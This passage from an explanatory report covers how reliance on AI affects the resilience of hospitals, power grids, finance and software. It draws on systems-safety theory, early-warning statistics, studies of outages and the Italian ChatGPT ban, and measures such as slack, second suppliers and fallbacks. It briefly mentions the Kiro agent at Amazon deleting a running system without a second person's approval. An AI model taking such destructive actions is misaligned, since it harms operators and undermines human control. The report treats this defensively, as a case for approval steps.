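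| Errors the nurse catches | 95% | 20% |
| Errors that reach the rota | 0.9 a year | 1.5 a year |

The new model is safer only if the nurse still catches more than half of its errors. Its accuracy score would reflect the tenfold improvement but not the change in the nurse's habits. An analyst following Rasmussen's account would ask what people have stopped doing since the model proved reliable, who gains from stopping, and whether anyone would notice the lost protection.

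Rasmussen doubted that a wider safety margin would be enough by itself, since the same pressures would tend to use it up. He preferred to make the boundary of safe operation visible and let people practise working near it. A weakness of his account is that investigators can easily find shortcuts after an accident and call them drift, but organisations that never had an accident take shortcuts too. A proper test would record organisations' checks before any accident, then compare those that later have one with those that don't.

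### Accidents in which every part works

In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue that AI developers rely too heavily on scores for individual models. One such score, the AUC (area under the curve), is the probability that a model that sorts cases into two groups ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one.

Suppose a model estimates each emergency patient's chance of needing a bed, and the estimates for 200 patients add up to 60 beds. A data fault then halves every estimate. The patients' ranking, and therefore the AUC, stays the same, but the hospital now prepares only 30 beds. Although a different score would detect this fault, no score for the model alone would show whether the hospital could open 30 more beds or who would notice that they were needed.

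Kroll and colleagues accept that good component scores are necessary but object to treating them as proof of safety. Their clearest example is Boeing's 737 MAX. Boeing argued to regulators that a new subsystem's success in a military tanker aircraft was sufficient evidence of its safety. The MAX version differed in important ways that pilots did not know about, and fatal accidents followed. Similarly, a model that performed well at one hospital may be used with different staff, equipment and routines at the next.

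The engineer Nancy Leveson treats accidents as failures to control a whole system. One of her standard examples is the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft lost in 1999. The jolt of its unfolding legs probably triggered a sensor signal that the software registered as touchdown, causing it to switch off the engines too early. Engineers knew to expect that signal, and the software did what its specification required.

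Leveson's method starts with the losses people want to avoid, such as a patient dying while waiting. Analysts then identify the hazardous conditions that could lead to those losses, and map who controls what, from the software up to managers and regulators. They examine each control action for four kinds of danger. For an AI component that calls in extra nurses, these might be:

| Danger | Example |
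|---|---|
| The action is missing | No request goes out after a coach crash |
| The action itself does harm | Nurses leave a full ward for a surge that never comes |
| The timing or order is wrong | Nurses arrive after the queue has formed |
| The action stops too soon or lasts too long | Extra nurses go home while patients are still waiting |

The next step is to find out how each could happen. For example, the model may receive no data about patients waiting in ambulances, or the hospital may not know that its supplier has updated the model. The people in charge also need to understand the automation accurately. Earl Wiener, who studied automated cockpits in the 1980s, found that pilots asked what the system was doing, why, and what it would do next. Automation in a power grid or a hospital could surprise its operators in the same way, even when it works as designed.

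Kroll and colleagues argue that AI is not so new that safety engineering has to start over. AI agents are a difficult case for this view because analysts cannot list everything an agent might type, whereas they can list every command of an engine controller. But analysts can still list outcomes to prevent. For example, Amazon could have required a second person's approval before Kiro deleted a running system, without predicting what would lead it to do so.

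The evidence in *Unsafe at any AUC* comes from disasters that investigators have already explained. Kroll and colleagues find the same preconditions, including constant rush and weak internal controls, throughout the information technology sector. If those conditions are common, they cannot by themselves predict which company will have the next serious accident.

### What the experts expect

Some experts also consider harms that may not have happened yet. Schön, Hoffmann and Becker (2025), in *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, list weaker socio-ecological resilience among the effects of AI's spread through the economy. The mechanisms they describe include rebound effects, in which greater efficiency leads people to use more of something, and path dependence, in which early choices become hard to reverse. Path dependence matters for recovery because an organisation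 that has dismantled its alternatives cannot fall back on them after a failure.

Schön and colleagues' claim about resilience is a reasoned judgement, not a measurement. They based it on a literature review and six interviews, two each on agriculture, oil and gas, and waste management. One of the three researchers chose the literature and sorted the interviews into categories from their framework. The interviews could therefore illustrate the framework but hardly test it, and Schön and colleagues say that the interviews are "not intended as primary empirical evidence". The researchers also deliberately concentrate on risks.

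Victor Galaz and colleagues surveyed AI in farming, forestry and fisheries in 2021 and warned of biased algorithms, unequal access, cascading failures, and trade-offs between efficiency and resilience. To illustrate the last of these, suppose one wheat variety yields 10 tonnes a hectare in ordinary years and 2 in a drought, while another yields 8 and 7. If droughts come once in ten years, the first has the higher average, 9.2 tonnes against 7.9. An AI adviser that maximised average yield would recommend the first variety to every farm in the district. If they all planted it, the next drought would cut the district's wheat harvest by 80 per cent. Researchers could look for such a loss of diversity by comparing the range of crops grown before and after farmers began to use AI advice.

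*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) presents even more speculative scenarios. In one, AI agents trade electricity in a smart grid, which could lead to problems including herding, tacit collusion and chaotic prices. As an illustration of herding, if the agents controlling 100,000 household batteries all respond to the same forecast of cheap power at 2 a.m., and each battery draws 5 kilowatts, they add 500 megawatts of demand at once. In another scenario, on social welfare, interactions between agents gradually produce an unofficial social score. Darius and colleagues call their approach exploratory, and such scenarios can identify problems worth testing for but can't show how likely they are.

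The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, considers both the harms and benefits of AI. It warns that people have less chance to intervene when AI agents act on their own, and that reliance on AI can weaken people's skills. Criminals and state-linked groups already use AI in cyberattacks, but defenders can use it too, and the report does not conclude which side will benefit more. Because safeguards will probably fail to prevent some incidents, it recommends stronger critical infrastructure and institutions better able to respond to new threats.

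Several of these predictions resemble something that has already happened, though the resemblance is often incomplete:

| Predicted harm | Nearest observed event | Important difference |
|---|---|---|
| AI agents destabilise a power grid by acting together | Data centres in Virginia left the grid together in 2024 | The data centres followed fixed rules |
| AI makes farming efficient but fragile | Specialised irrigation brought an Australian region close to a threshold | No AI was involved |
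| Reliance on AI weakens skills needed in a crisis | Polish doctors found fewer adenomas without AI | Other changes may explain the fall, and there was no crisis |
| AI-assisted attacks make services less resilient | Attackers already use AI | The combined effect of AI on attack and defence is unknown |

The experts partly rely on one another's evidence, so their agreement adds less support than independent agreement would. Schön and colleagues cite the 2021 survey by Galaz and colleagues, and the international report's evidence on lost skills includes the Polish colonoscopy study. If a better study overturned the colonoscopy result, every assessment that relied on it would have to change.

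## Measuring how much resilience is left

To judge how large a shock a particular hospital could take tomorrow, managers can look for statistical signs that recovery is slowing, study what happened when an AI service suddenly became unavailable, or cause a disturbance on purpose and time the recovery. Incident counts and expert forecasts don't show how much one hospital could take. Its daily figures don't either, because output can rise as a system nears collapse, as it did for the fishery in the harvest example.

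### Why fluctuations grow near a threshold

The fish stock recovered more slowly from small losses as the harvest approached its limit. Researchers call this critical slowing down. It can show up in ordinary records, because the effects of one small disturbance are still present when the next arrives.

Let x(t) be the difference between a hospital's queue on day t and its usual length. Suppose

x(t+1) = a x(t) + noise

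Here a is the share of today's difference that remains tomorrow, and the noise is a new, independent disturbance each day with variance s². Let V be the variance of x, which stays the same from day to day if nothing about the hospital changes. Multiplying x by a multiplies its variance by a², and the variances of independent quantities add up, so

V = a²V + s², which gives V = s²/(1 − a²)

The correlation between one day's reading and the next is simply a.

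| a (correlation between successive days) | Days until half a disturbance is gone | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.3 s² |
| 0.7 | 1.9 | 2.0 s² |
| 0.9 | 6.6 | 5.3 s² |
| 0.95 | 13.5 | 10.3 s² |

Raising *a* from 0.5 to 0.9 increases the variance about fourfold, even though the disturbances are no larger. An analyst can therefore look for rising variance and correlation without knowing where the threshold is. In the harvest example, the correlation between readings one time unit apart rises from 0.55 to 0.82 when the harvest increases from 0.16 to 0.24.

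Slowing recovery can warn of a threshold only if the system approaches it gradually. If one coach crash pushes a hospital from comfortable to overwhelmed, there is no slowing beforehand to detect.

### False alarms and missed warnings

Variance is unreliable by itself because it also rises when disturbances get larger. If s doubles, the variance quadruples even though the system recovers as fast as before. *Prospects for acoustically monitoring ecosystem tipping points* (2025) gives the example of a once-in-a-century drought and recommends checking that variance and correlation show similar trends. Variance can also fall near a threshold if data are limited or outside disturbances weaken.

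Checking both signals doesn't rule out a false alarm. According to *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (2026), both can rise in a purely linear system, which has no tipping point, if the pattern of correlated disturbances changes. During a flu epidemic, for example, a day with unusually many arrivals tends to be followed by another. Suppose a stays at 0.5 while the correlation between successive days' disturbances rises from 0 to 0.5. The queue's day-to-day correlation then rises from 0.5 to 0.8 and its variance rises by two-thirds, even though the hospital recovers from each disturbance as quickly as before.

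A system can also approach a threshold without a clear signal, so the lack of one is no evidence that the threshold is far away. *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (2026) shows that when a system has many variables, stable behaviour in some can mask slower recovery in others. For example, a hospital that tracks only its queue could miss that its pool of willing overtime staff takes longer to recover after each busy week.

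Poor data quality also makes resilience harder to measure. *Data gaps and outliers distort critical-slowing-down-based resilience indicators* (Liu, Morr and colleagues, 2026) proves that two common estimates of recovery speed, one based on variance and one on correlation, are algebraically related in any record without gaps, and that their agreement depends mostly on the first reading. Some researchers had treated this agreement as a sign that the method suited their data, but even a list of random numbers produces it.

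Gaps in the data break this relationship because one missing day removes one reading from the variance but two pairs of consecutive readings from the correlation. In simulated records of 1,000 readings, removing 1 per cent was enough to distort it. Satellite records of evergreen broadleaf forest lacked 66 per cent of their readings, mostly because of cloud, compared with 1.6 per cent for closed shrubland. Agreement varied with the type of vegetation, and Liu and colleagues could largely reproduce this variation from the gaps alone.

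Outliers are more dangerous because they make a system look more resilient than it is. A faulty reading usually differs from the readings before and after it, so it lowers the measured correlation. If the true value of a is 0.9 and recording errors increase the variance by 50%, the measured correlation is 0.9/1.5, or 0.6, and a warning would come late.

Even a perfect record gives an imprecise estimate of *a* if it is short. With 50 weekly readings, an estimate near 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.12, so a year of weekly data is not enough to reliably distinguish 0.5 from 0.6.

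### How the signals have done in practice

Bee colonies are a good test of early warning signals because many of them collapse and sensors can record their temperature continuously. *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (2026) reports that some signals came several weeks before a detectable change in temperature. A warning threshold based on daily data missed two hives, but more frequent readings fixed that problem. The study could not establish how much notice a beekeeper would get, because it had few hives and nobody knew exactly when each colony died. It also notes that near some kinds of tipping point the average itself declines steadily and may predict collapse more directly.

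*Early Warning Signals Appear Long Before Dropping Out* (2026) tested warning signals in people's records from before they dropped out. One signal, how lopsided the fluctuations are, flagged 40 per cent of the records, and another, how often extreme values occur, flagged 47 per cent.

A detection rate is of little use without the false alarm rate. Suppose 10 hospitals in 1,000 are close to a threshold, and a signal flags 80 per cent of those and 10 per cent of the rest. It raises 107 alarms, of which 8 are correct. A regulator could reasonably use such an alarm to decide which hospitals to examine more closely, but not to close a ward.

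In 2012, Eduardo Cotilla-Sanchez, Paul Hines and Christopher Danforth reported that power grid measurements taken before the August 1996 blackout in western North America showed signs of slowing. They chose a record that they knew ended in a blackout, so their result doesn't show how often such signs are false alarms. In 2016, Vishwesha Guttal and colleagues reported that five US and European share indices showed no critical slowing down before major crashes, though their variance did rise. Market crashes may therefore not involve this kind of threshold. No one seems to have published a test of these signals on a system run by AI.

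A group of hospitals could also compare its members at a single moment instead of following one for years. *A theory of spatial early warning signals for tipping points* (2026) explains why each member's usual level must be subtracted first. A city hospital always has a longer queue than a rural one, and this permanent difference can hide the small fluctuations that provide the warning.

### When a controller hides the signal

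Suppose an AI component watches the queue and calls in staff to remove a further share c of any excess. The equation becomes

x(t+1) = (a − c) x(t) + noise

Over several years the hospital loses experienced staff, and *a* rises from 0.5 to 0.9. The AI component compensates by raising *c* from 0 to 0.4. The difference *a* − *c* stays at 0.5, so the variance and correlation of the queue do not change. This is one way variance stops working as an indicator, as Carpenter and colleagues warned. If *a* then rises to 1.1 and *c* to 0.6, the queue still looks the same, but without the AI component any excess would grow by 10 per cent a day.

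The signals reflect the hospital's quick recovery while the controller works, but not how much the hospital relies on the controller. That reliance appears in the corrections, whose typical size grows from zero to 0.46s when a reaches 0.9 and 0.69s when a reaches 1.1. A hospital should therefore track agency bookings, overtime and cancelled operations as well as waiting times. An agency can send only so many nurses, so a hospital that uses most of them in an ordinary week can't add many more in a bad one.

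### When Italy blocked ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT for about four weeks in April 2023 over privacy concerns. The sudden ban let researchers compare Italian software developers with developers in nearby countries who kept their access.

*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) reported that developers' output fell by about half for two working days and then recovered. The paper measured output as the chance that a developer published a new version of a program on a given day, which was normally only about 2.4 per cent. The drop appeared only among developers who listed an employer or other organisation, and their total activity did not change significantly.

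Kreitmeir and Raschky replaced that paper with a larger study, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which followed more than 36,000 developers and found no significant effect on overall output in the first four working days. However, the share of Italian developers who closed a reported problem on a given day fell by about a third. For two days, less experienced developers were about 10 per cent more likely to be active. One possible reason is that ChatGPT in 2023 often gave them faulty code, which took time to fix.

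*Beyond Code* (2025) covered the whole ban, with 88,022 developers in Italy, France and Portugal. It counted new projects, code changes and proposed changes, and found 6.4 per cent fewer in Italy than expected. After the ban ended, the figure was not significantly different from its level before the ban. The two larger studies are compatible because one measured whether a developer did anything on a given day and the other measured how much they did over a month.

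Many Italians probably got round the ban. Searches for virtual private networks, which can make a user appear to be in another country, jumped on the first working day. Use of one kind of connection to Tor, a network that hides a user's location, was about 9 per cent higher that week. The coding assistant GitHub Copilot and the chatbots Claude and Bard also remained available. The ban therefore shows the effect of losing one supplier while others still worked, and a failure shared by several suppliers could do more damage.

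Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues found in *The impact of generative AI on information processing* that Italian financial analysts used less AI during the ban and issued fewer earnings forecasts than foreign analysts who covered the same company.

### Trading during outages

Outages are shorter than the Italian ban but more numerous. Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025), in *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?*, used ChatGPT outages to test whether investors relied on it. Trading volume on the New York Stock Exchange was roughly 6 per cent below average during eight major outages between February and August 2023, according to SMU, the Singapore university where Cheng works. The effect was stronger for companies with fresh news.

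Lower trading volume is not necessarily a loss of function. During the outages, share prices fluctuated less and each trade moved them less, which Cheng and colleagues attribute to a fall in trading by informed investors. They also found that AI-assisted trading makes prices more informative in the long run, so losing ChatGPT permanently might matter more than a short outage. WashU Olin's *ChatGPT can level the playing field for retail investors* (2025) reports separate research in which small investors' trades had begun to follow the conclusions an AI would draw from company news, but stopped doing so during outages.

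The newest evidence comes from automated trading on Ethereum, a public blockchain that records both when somebody releases a new trading program and what the program then does. Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, compiled a registry of 5,868 outages at AI companies and related services from 2025 and 2026, and estimated what happens around an eight-hour outage at Anthropic or OpenAI:

| Day | Traders releasing a new program, relative to usual | 95% confidence interval |
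|---|---|---|
| Day of the outage | 0.67 | 0.49 to 0.92 |
| One day later | 0.82 | 0.57 to 1.17 |
| Two days later | 0.66 | 0.51 to 0.86 |
| Three days later | 1.23 | 0.90 to 1.69 |

Over the four days, releases fell by about 15 per cent. The second dip would make sense if an outage also delays programs that were still two days from completion. Programs already running carried on as usual, and trades that exploit price differences stayed at 0.99 of their normal rate during outages. These programs have to act in milliseconds, much faster than a language model in a data centre can answer.

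Forced sales of borrowers' collateral do not fit this pattern. During outages, they were between about a fifth and a half of their usual number, and Wu could not explain why. The blockchain also does not show whether traders switched to another AI supplier, waited or wrote the code themselves.

The case shows the difference between two kinds of dependence on AI. An outage stops the work at once if an AI component makes decisions minute by minute. If people use AI only to build or improve a system, the system keeps running during an outage, but they cannot change it as quickly. A long outage would be most harmful if conditions changed and the old programs no longer suited them.

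People may also keep some of the benefit of an AI tool when it fails. Wu cites research by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond in which customer-support staff who had used an AI assistant for several months still worked faster when it went down, apparently because they had learned from it.

Exposure to outages has grown since 2023. In 14 per cent of all hours between January 2025 and mid-October 2026, at least one of the 17 AI companies in Wu's registry had a disruption that affected developers. US users filed 3.7 million problem reports between January 2025 and April 2026, according to ICTbusiness' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows*. But it's harder to say whether each outage now does more damage. Wu found that program releases initially dropped by almost the same amount in 2026 as in 2025, but the margin of error is wide enough to include a large change in either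 direction. Nobody has repeated the Italian comparison since some developers began handing whole tasks to AI agents, so the 6.4 per cent figure may be a poor guide to the effect of a similar ban today.

### Causing a disturbance on purpose

A deliberate disturbance avoids some of the problems with warning signals, because the tester knows its size and when it began. In the harvest example, a small loss takes three times as long to fade at a harvest of 0.24 as at 0.16. An observer could see that difference after one small shock instead of estimating it from years of noisy data.

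The mildest test is a calculation, such as a bank stress test, in which regulators specify a severe recession and each bank works out whether its capital would cover the losses. This can miss how banks affect one another. In an exercise that ended in 2024, the Bank of England asked about 50 financial firms how they would respond to the same market shock, then ran a second round that took account of everyone's responses. Some investment funds had counted on borrowing from banks that did not plan to lend to them, a mismatch no firm could have found by testing itself.

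Software engineers go further and break parts of live systems. The video service Netflix built a program called Chaos Monkey that shuts down its servers at random during working hours, when engineers are there to respond. In later experiments, Netflix sent a small share of its users to a version of the service with a deliberate fault and a similar share to an intact version, then compared how many in each group could start a video. Engineers can stop this kind of controlled experiment quickly if users suffer.

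A similar experiment on Cloudflare's bot detection could have fed an oversized file to a few machines and checked whether websites stayed up. Engineers can run such experiments on an AI component by withholding its output, delaying it or replacing it with something wrong. Wrong output is the harder test, because staff notice a blank screen more easily than a plausible but wrong number.

### A sound test for a hospital

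Suppose a hospital wants to know whether its forecasting model has made the emergency department less resilient. It could switch the model off without telling the staff on shift, then send in 40 volunteers posing as casualties over an hour. In other drills, the model could stay on but predict only half the beds needed. Senior doctors not taking part would watch over the real patients and stop the drill if anyone was at risk.

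The hospital should record how far performance falls, how long it takes to recover and how much harm results. In this invented example, each department works at its lowest rate until it recovers:

| | Department A | Department B |
|---|---|---|
| Usual rate | 20 patients an hour | 20 patients an hour |
| Lowest rate | 10 an hour | 16 an hour |
| Time to recover | 4 hours | 20 hours |
| Treatments delayed | 40 | 80 |

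Department A has the deeper loss and B delays twice as many treatments, but neither number measures harm. If A delays treating a heart attack while B delays treating only sprained ankles, A has done worse. The hospital should therefore separately record delays for patients who need treatment within minutes, including what would have happened to simulated patients in that group.

The comparison is the part that testers most easily leave out. A drill with the model switched off shows how well staff manage without it today, but not how well they would have managed had they never used it. For that, the hospital needs similar departments that do not have the model yet. A region that introduces it in stages could draw lots for the order and run the same drill everywhere before and after. Suppose the results were:

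| Situation during the surge | Treatments delayed |
|---|---|
| Department has never used the model | 60 |
| Department uses the model, and it works | 40 |
| Department uses the model, and it fails | 120 |

The model then reduces delays on average unless it fails in more than a quarter of surges. Ordinary outage records may underestimate that share, because a power cut or cyberattack could cause both a surge and a model failure.

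A power grid's control room is easier to test because operators already train on simulators. Researchers can give many crews the same simulated line failure, with and without an AI adviser, and no customer loses power. One drill is not enough in either setting. Even if a department passes 12 independent drills in a row, its chance of failing the next one could be as high as 22 per cent (the upper end of a 95 per cent confidence range).

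### Shocks that nobody tests

An emergency department that copes with 40 casualties one day might fail with 45, or with 40 on another day with different staff. Testers can raise the number in steps and watch for recovery times that grow faster than the load, which may mean the limit is near. To find the exact limit, they would have to exceed it.

Tests can also change what people prepare for. If hospital managers know that every drill simulates a coach crash, they may move training and supplies towards coach crashes. Drill results then improve while the hospital gets worse at handling a chemical leak. Keeping the scenario secret helps, though staff will still learn which kinds of scenario the testers prefer.

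Failures can combine in too many ways to test them all. A system with 20 components has 190 possible pairs of failures and 1,140 possible groups of three. At one test a week, the groups of three alone would take about 22 years, and by then most of the components would be different. A drill at one hospital also leaves neighbouring hospitals free to help, which they could not do if they all relied on the same AI supplier and its system failed everywhere at once.

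The greater difficulty is that people can only test for shocks they have thought of. Nobody managing the Lake Michigan trout in the 1930s would have tested the stock against sea lampreys. Drills can still show whether staff notice early that a plan isn't working, find help outside their usual routines and drop less urgent work. Those habits should help in many kinds of surprise, but a good score in a rehearsed emergency is only indirect evidence of how people will handle one the testers never imagined.

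## Measures that add resilience, including AI itself

Earlier warning lets people prepare for some events that would otherwise surprise them, and this is where AI has its best record so far. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which supplies forecasts to national weather services, put a machine-learning model into full operation in February 2025. ECMWF reports that the model outperforms conventional physics-based models by up to 20 per cent on many measures, including tropical cyclone tracks.

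A Google DeepMind model forecast storms in real time during the 2025 Atlantic hurricane season. In preliminary figures from Brian McNoldy, a hurricane researcher at the University of Miami, its five-day forecasts missed a storm's position by an average of 165 nautical miles, compared with 360 for the main US physics-based model. The US model had a poor year, so the comparison overstates the AI model's advantage, and one season contains few storms. But the AI model was also more accurate than the official forecasts, which experts make using many models.

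Grey Nearing and colleagues at Google reported in 2024 that a learned model could predict extreme floods on rivers without gauges five days ahead, at least as reliably as a leading global system's same-day estimates. Google publishes the model's forecasts in more than 80 countries, but this test used past river records and did not measure how many people evacuated in time.

California's fire agency tested AI on its network of mountain cameras in the summer of 2023. Within two months, the software had spotted 77 fires before anyone called 911. That count comes from the agency itself and doesn't cover how many false alarms staff had to check or how much early detection limited the fires' size.

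Zella King and colleagues (2022) built a system for a London teaching hospital that uses live records to forecast how many emergency patients will need a bed. Its average error was 4.0 admissions, against 6.5 for a simple benchmark. With models built on visits during the Covid-19 pandemic, the system's error was 4.2 and the benchmark's was 4.9. The system's advantage therefore shrank from 38 per cent to 14 per cent when the hospital was under most strain. King and colleagues did not measure whether the forecasts reduced patients' waiting times.

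### Power grids: deployed, simulated and claimed

The best field results on restoring power come from automation that follows fixed rules. In 2014 the US Department of Energy reported on five utilities whose equipment locates a fault, isolates it and reroutes power around it. Over 266 operations in one year, the equipment reduced the number of customers who lost power by up to 45 per cent and the total minutes without power by up to 51 per cent. Both figures are relative to an estimate of what would have happened without the equipment.

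Most demonstrations of learned controllers have been in simulation. The French grid operator RTE has run competitions in which AI agents keep a simulated grid working after lines fail, but the agents face only the failures that the organisers programmed.

Some claims about AI concern money more than resilience. Google and DeepMind said in 2019 that machine learning had raised the value of Google's wind power by roughly 20 per cent, compared with making no advance commitments to deliver electricity. That is a weak baseline, and making wind power more valuable doesn't necessarily help the grid withstand a storm.

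Britain's grid operator reported in 2019 that machine learning had improved its solar forecasts by a third. Better forecasts add resilience only if the operator does not respond by cutting its reserve of power stations.

In the more convincing cases, AI added information or options while the older arrangements stayed in place. People can still report a fire by telephone, and ECMWF still runs its physics-based model. Besides serving as a backup, the physics-based system helps produce the description of the current atmosphere from which the AI forecast starts. If ECMWF retired that system, it would need another way to produce this description.

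### Spare capacity

Slack is the most general protection, since a spare bed is useful whatever caused the surge. Its value rises steeply as a hospital fills up. In this invented example, a hospital has 100 beds, and the number of patients who need one varies randomly from day to day:

| Average number of patients needing a bed | Days a year with too few beds |
|---|---|
| 85 | 18 |
| 90 | 49 |
| 95 | 103 |

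Cutting the average number of spare beds from 15 to 10 nearly triples the number of bad days. Adrian Bagust and colleagues found a similar pattern in a 1999 hospital simulation, with discernible risk above about 85 per cent occupancy and regular shortages at 90 per cent. Neither calculation gives a safe limit for every hospital, because small hospitals need proportionally more spare beds.

The cost of slack is obvious on quiet days, when it sits unused. Slack can also run out, and it fails if it is the wrong kind, since ten empty beds are little use without nurses. Nor does it correct bad decisions. If a faulty forecast sends the spare nurses to the wrong ward, the hospital has enough staff in total but too few where the patients are.

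### A second model or supplier

A second supplier protects an organisation when only the first one fails. Even a small shared cause of failure can remove most of that protection, as in the earlier calculation for three hospitals.

Suppose each AI supplier is down 1 per cent of the time through faults of its own, each cloud provider is down 0.2 per cent of the time, and these failures are independent:

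| Arrangement | Hours a year with no AI service |
|---|---|
| One supplier | 105 |
| Two suppliers on the same cloud | 18 |
| Two suppliers on different clouds | 1.3 |

A second supplier helps a great deal even on the same cloud, but the cloud then causes most of the remaining failures. Suppliers are likely to share a cloud in practice. The three largest providers accounted for 73 per cent of the cloud provision and 44 per cent of the model provision that UK financial firms reported in a 2024 survey, according to *BoE/FCA*, a summary by the law firm CMS. Form3, a payments company, runs its service on several clouds at once so that payments continue if one fails, according to its own statement in The Paypers' *HM Treasury names five new UK CTPs*.

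Suppliers can also become unavailable for reasons unrelated to engineering. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes how the US government ordered Anthropic on 12 June 2026 to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, and full access did not return until 1 July. A customer using one model as the backup for the other would have lost both.

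Organisations that keep two suppliers ready must pay for both subscriptions and test every important task on both models. They may also have to give up features that only one model offers. Shelby (2026), in *The AI Resilience Gap*, recommends putting a common software layer between the organisation's programs and the models, so that engineers can replace one model without rebuilding everything. The programs then share a dependence on that layer, which can also fail.

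Using models from different suppliers protects less against wrong answers than against outages. The models often make the same mistakes, as the tests on exam questions showed, and both will give wrong answers if the hospital feeds them the same corrupted arrivals data.

### Limits on how far and how fast failures spread

In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its customers' Windows computers. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but by Microsoft's estimate 8.5 million machines had crashed, and many needed manual repair. If the update had gone to one machine in a hundred during those 78 minutes, about 85,000 would have crashed. CrowdStrike has since adopted staged releases, as Cloudflare did after its own outages.

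Engineers can limit an AI component in similar ways. They can give an agent access to only one system for one hour, cap the number of changes it makes before a person reviews them, or let a forecast alter the rota by at most three nurses a day. Trading halts apply the same idea to a whole market. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, argues that automatic circuit-breakers suit accidental failures, including those where AI agents interact too quickly for people to step in, because people can design the breakers in advance and reset them quickly.

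All these limits slow down good changes as well as bad ones. After a coach crash, the cap of three nurses would block a correct request for twelve, so somebody must be able to override it. Staged release also misses faults that appear only in rare conditions. A new version of the forecasting model could pass every stage during a month of ordinary days, then fail at all the hospitals in the first heatwave.

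### Fallbacks that work

When prevention fails, an organisation can try to shut down some functions in an orderly way to keep the rest running. On 9 August 2019, lightning struck a power line in England and several generators went offline. Britain's grid lost nearly 1,900 megawatts of generation. The operator held about 1,000 megawatts in reserve, enough for the largest single loss it had to plan for, so automatic equipment cut about 5 per cent of demand to keep the rest of the grid running. This disconnected 1.1 million customers, whose power was restored within about 45 minutes.

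The railway did less well. Some trains shut themselves down when the grid's frequency fell and could not restart until a technician reached them, so passengers were stuck for hours after the electricity was back. The grid had a planned way to lose part of its function and recover, but those trains had no equivalent plan for recovery.

Shelby sorts AI components by what happens without them. An organisation can replace a *substitutable* component with another model, and can manage without a *degradable* one by using a manual process or a simpler program. An *irreducible* component has no workable alternative. Shelby warns that a component can become irreducible without anyone deciding that it should. For example, a bank may list its call centre as the fallback for an AI assistant, then shrink the call centre because the assistant works so well. Shelby calls a fallback "fictional" if nobody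 staffs it or still has the skill to run it.

A working fallback helps only if staff know when to switch to it. A model can become less accurate while still answering on time and in the right format, so a monitor that checks only whether it responds will not detect the problem. Shelby therefore wants firms to set limits on errors as well as downtime, and to test models regularly on cases with known answers. For example, the hospital could rerun the model on twenty past days each morning. These tests would show if the supplier had changed the model, but not if a new housing estate had changed the pattern of arrivals, so staff would also need to compare each day's forecast with the actual arrivals.

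More realistic fallbacks cost more money. Staff, old software and printed lists all need upkeep, and drills take people away from other work. A fallback is most useful for an outage of hours or days. A manual process that copes on a quiet day may fail if the AI goes down during a surge, and exhausted staff cannot keep it going for weeks.

Shelby's framework uses invented examples and has not been trialled. *SoK* (2026), a review of AI security in critical infrastructure, also lists manual fallback among the things incident response must support. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) says that incident plans, such as those for deciding when to cut off access to a model or return to an earlier version, need testing in exercises before organisations adopt them widely.

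### Protected practice

A manual fallback depends on people who can still do the work. An organisation can protect their skill by setting aside time for them to work without AI, but this may mean worse results for some patients or customers. If AI raises a clinic's detection rate from 28 to 34 per cent, doing one colonoscopy in ten without it lowers the overall rate to 33.4 per cent, or six fewer detections per thousand examinations. The patients whose detections are missed do not benefit from the practice their doctors get.

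Staff can sometimes practise their own skills while still using the AI. The head nurse could write down a forecast twice a week before opening the model's. This would take perhaps twenty minutes and would leave a record of how well the department could manage without the model. Such practice is harder to arrange in colonoscopy, where the AI marks the screen while the doctor is looking at it.

Protected practice is a reasonable precaution, but nobody has measured its effect. The evidence for it comes mainly from the earlier studies of pilots and of people learning with AI help. No trial described so far has assigned some AI users to regular unaided practice and then tested them in an emergency.

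Practising a task without the AI helps people cope when the AI is unavailable or makes a plausible mistake. For example, a nurse who still makes forecasts is more likely to notice a strange one from the AI. Practice cannot help where people are too slow to take over, as with the Gripen fighter or a program that trades in milliseconds. Such systems need a simpler automatic fallback or a safe way to stop.

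### Why firms buy too little resilience

Most of these measures cost one organisation money and benefit several. Suppose five banks depend on one another's payments, and each can buy a backup for £10 million a year. A backup saves the bank that buys it £6 million in expected losses and each of the other four £3 million. The group saves £18 million, but the buyer is £4 million worse off, so no bank buys one. If all five did, each would pay £10 million and save £18 million in expected losses.

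The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee recognised this kind of problem before the recent growth in AI. In 2021 it concluded that, without more direct oversight, reliance on a few cloud and other critical providers could increase risks to financial stability (HM Treasury, 2024). Battu's model of lost skill describes a similar problem, in which users gain time while others share the harm.

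Firms also find it hard to pay more for a resilient AI supplier when they can't tell it from a fragile one. In a 2026 survey by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), 24 per cent of firms reported deep knowledge of the AI systems they had bought, compared with 77 per cent for systems they had built. *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026) reports that 81 per cent relied on contracts and vendors' assurances.

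Dependence on outside suppliers is growing anyway. They provided the AI in 53 per cent of the systems that firms rated most important, up from 35 per cent in 2024. Forty per cent of respondents rate critical dependencies on outside suppliers as a high or severe concern, and 63 per cent expect to do so within three years. Concern alone won't persuade a bank to buy the backup in the example, because the backup would still cost the bank £4 million more than the bank would gain from it.

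Power grid operators get around this problem by paying power stations and batteries to stand by, and spreading the cost over everyone who uses electricity. This works because an operator can measure whether a battery delivered its power. It is harder to measure whether a bank could run for three days without its AI supplier, so regulators have mostly required firms to plan and test instead.

### What the rules require in late 2026

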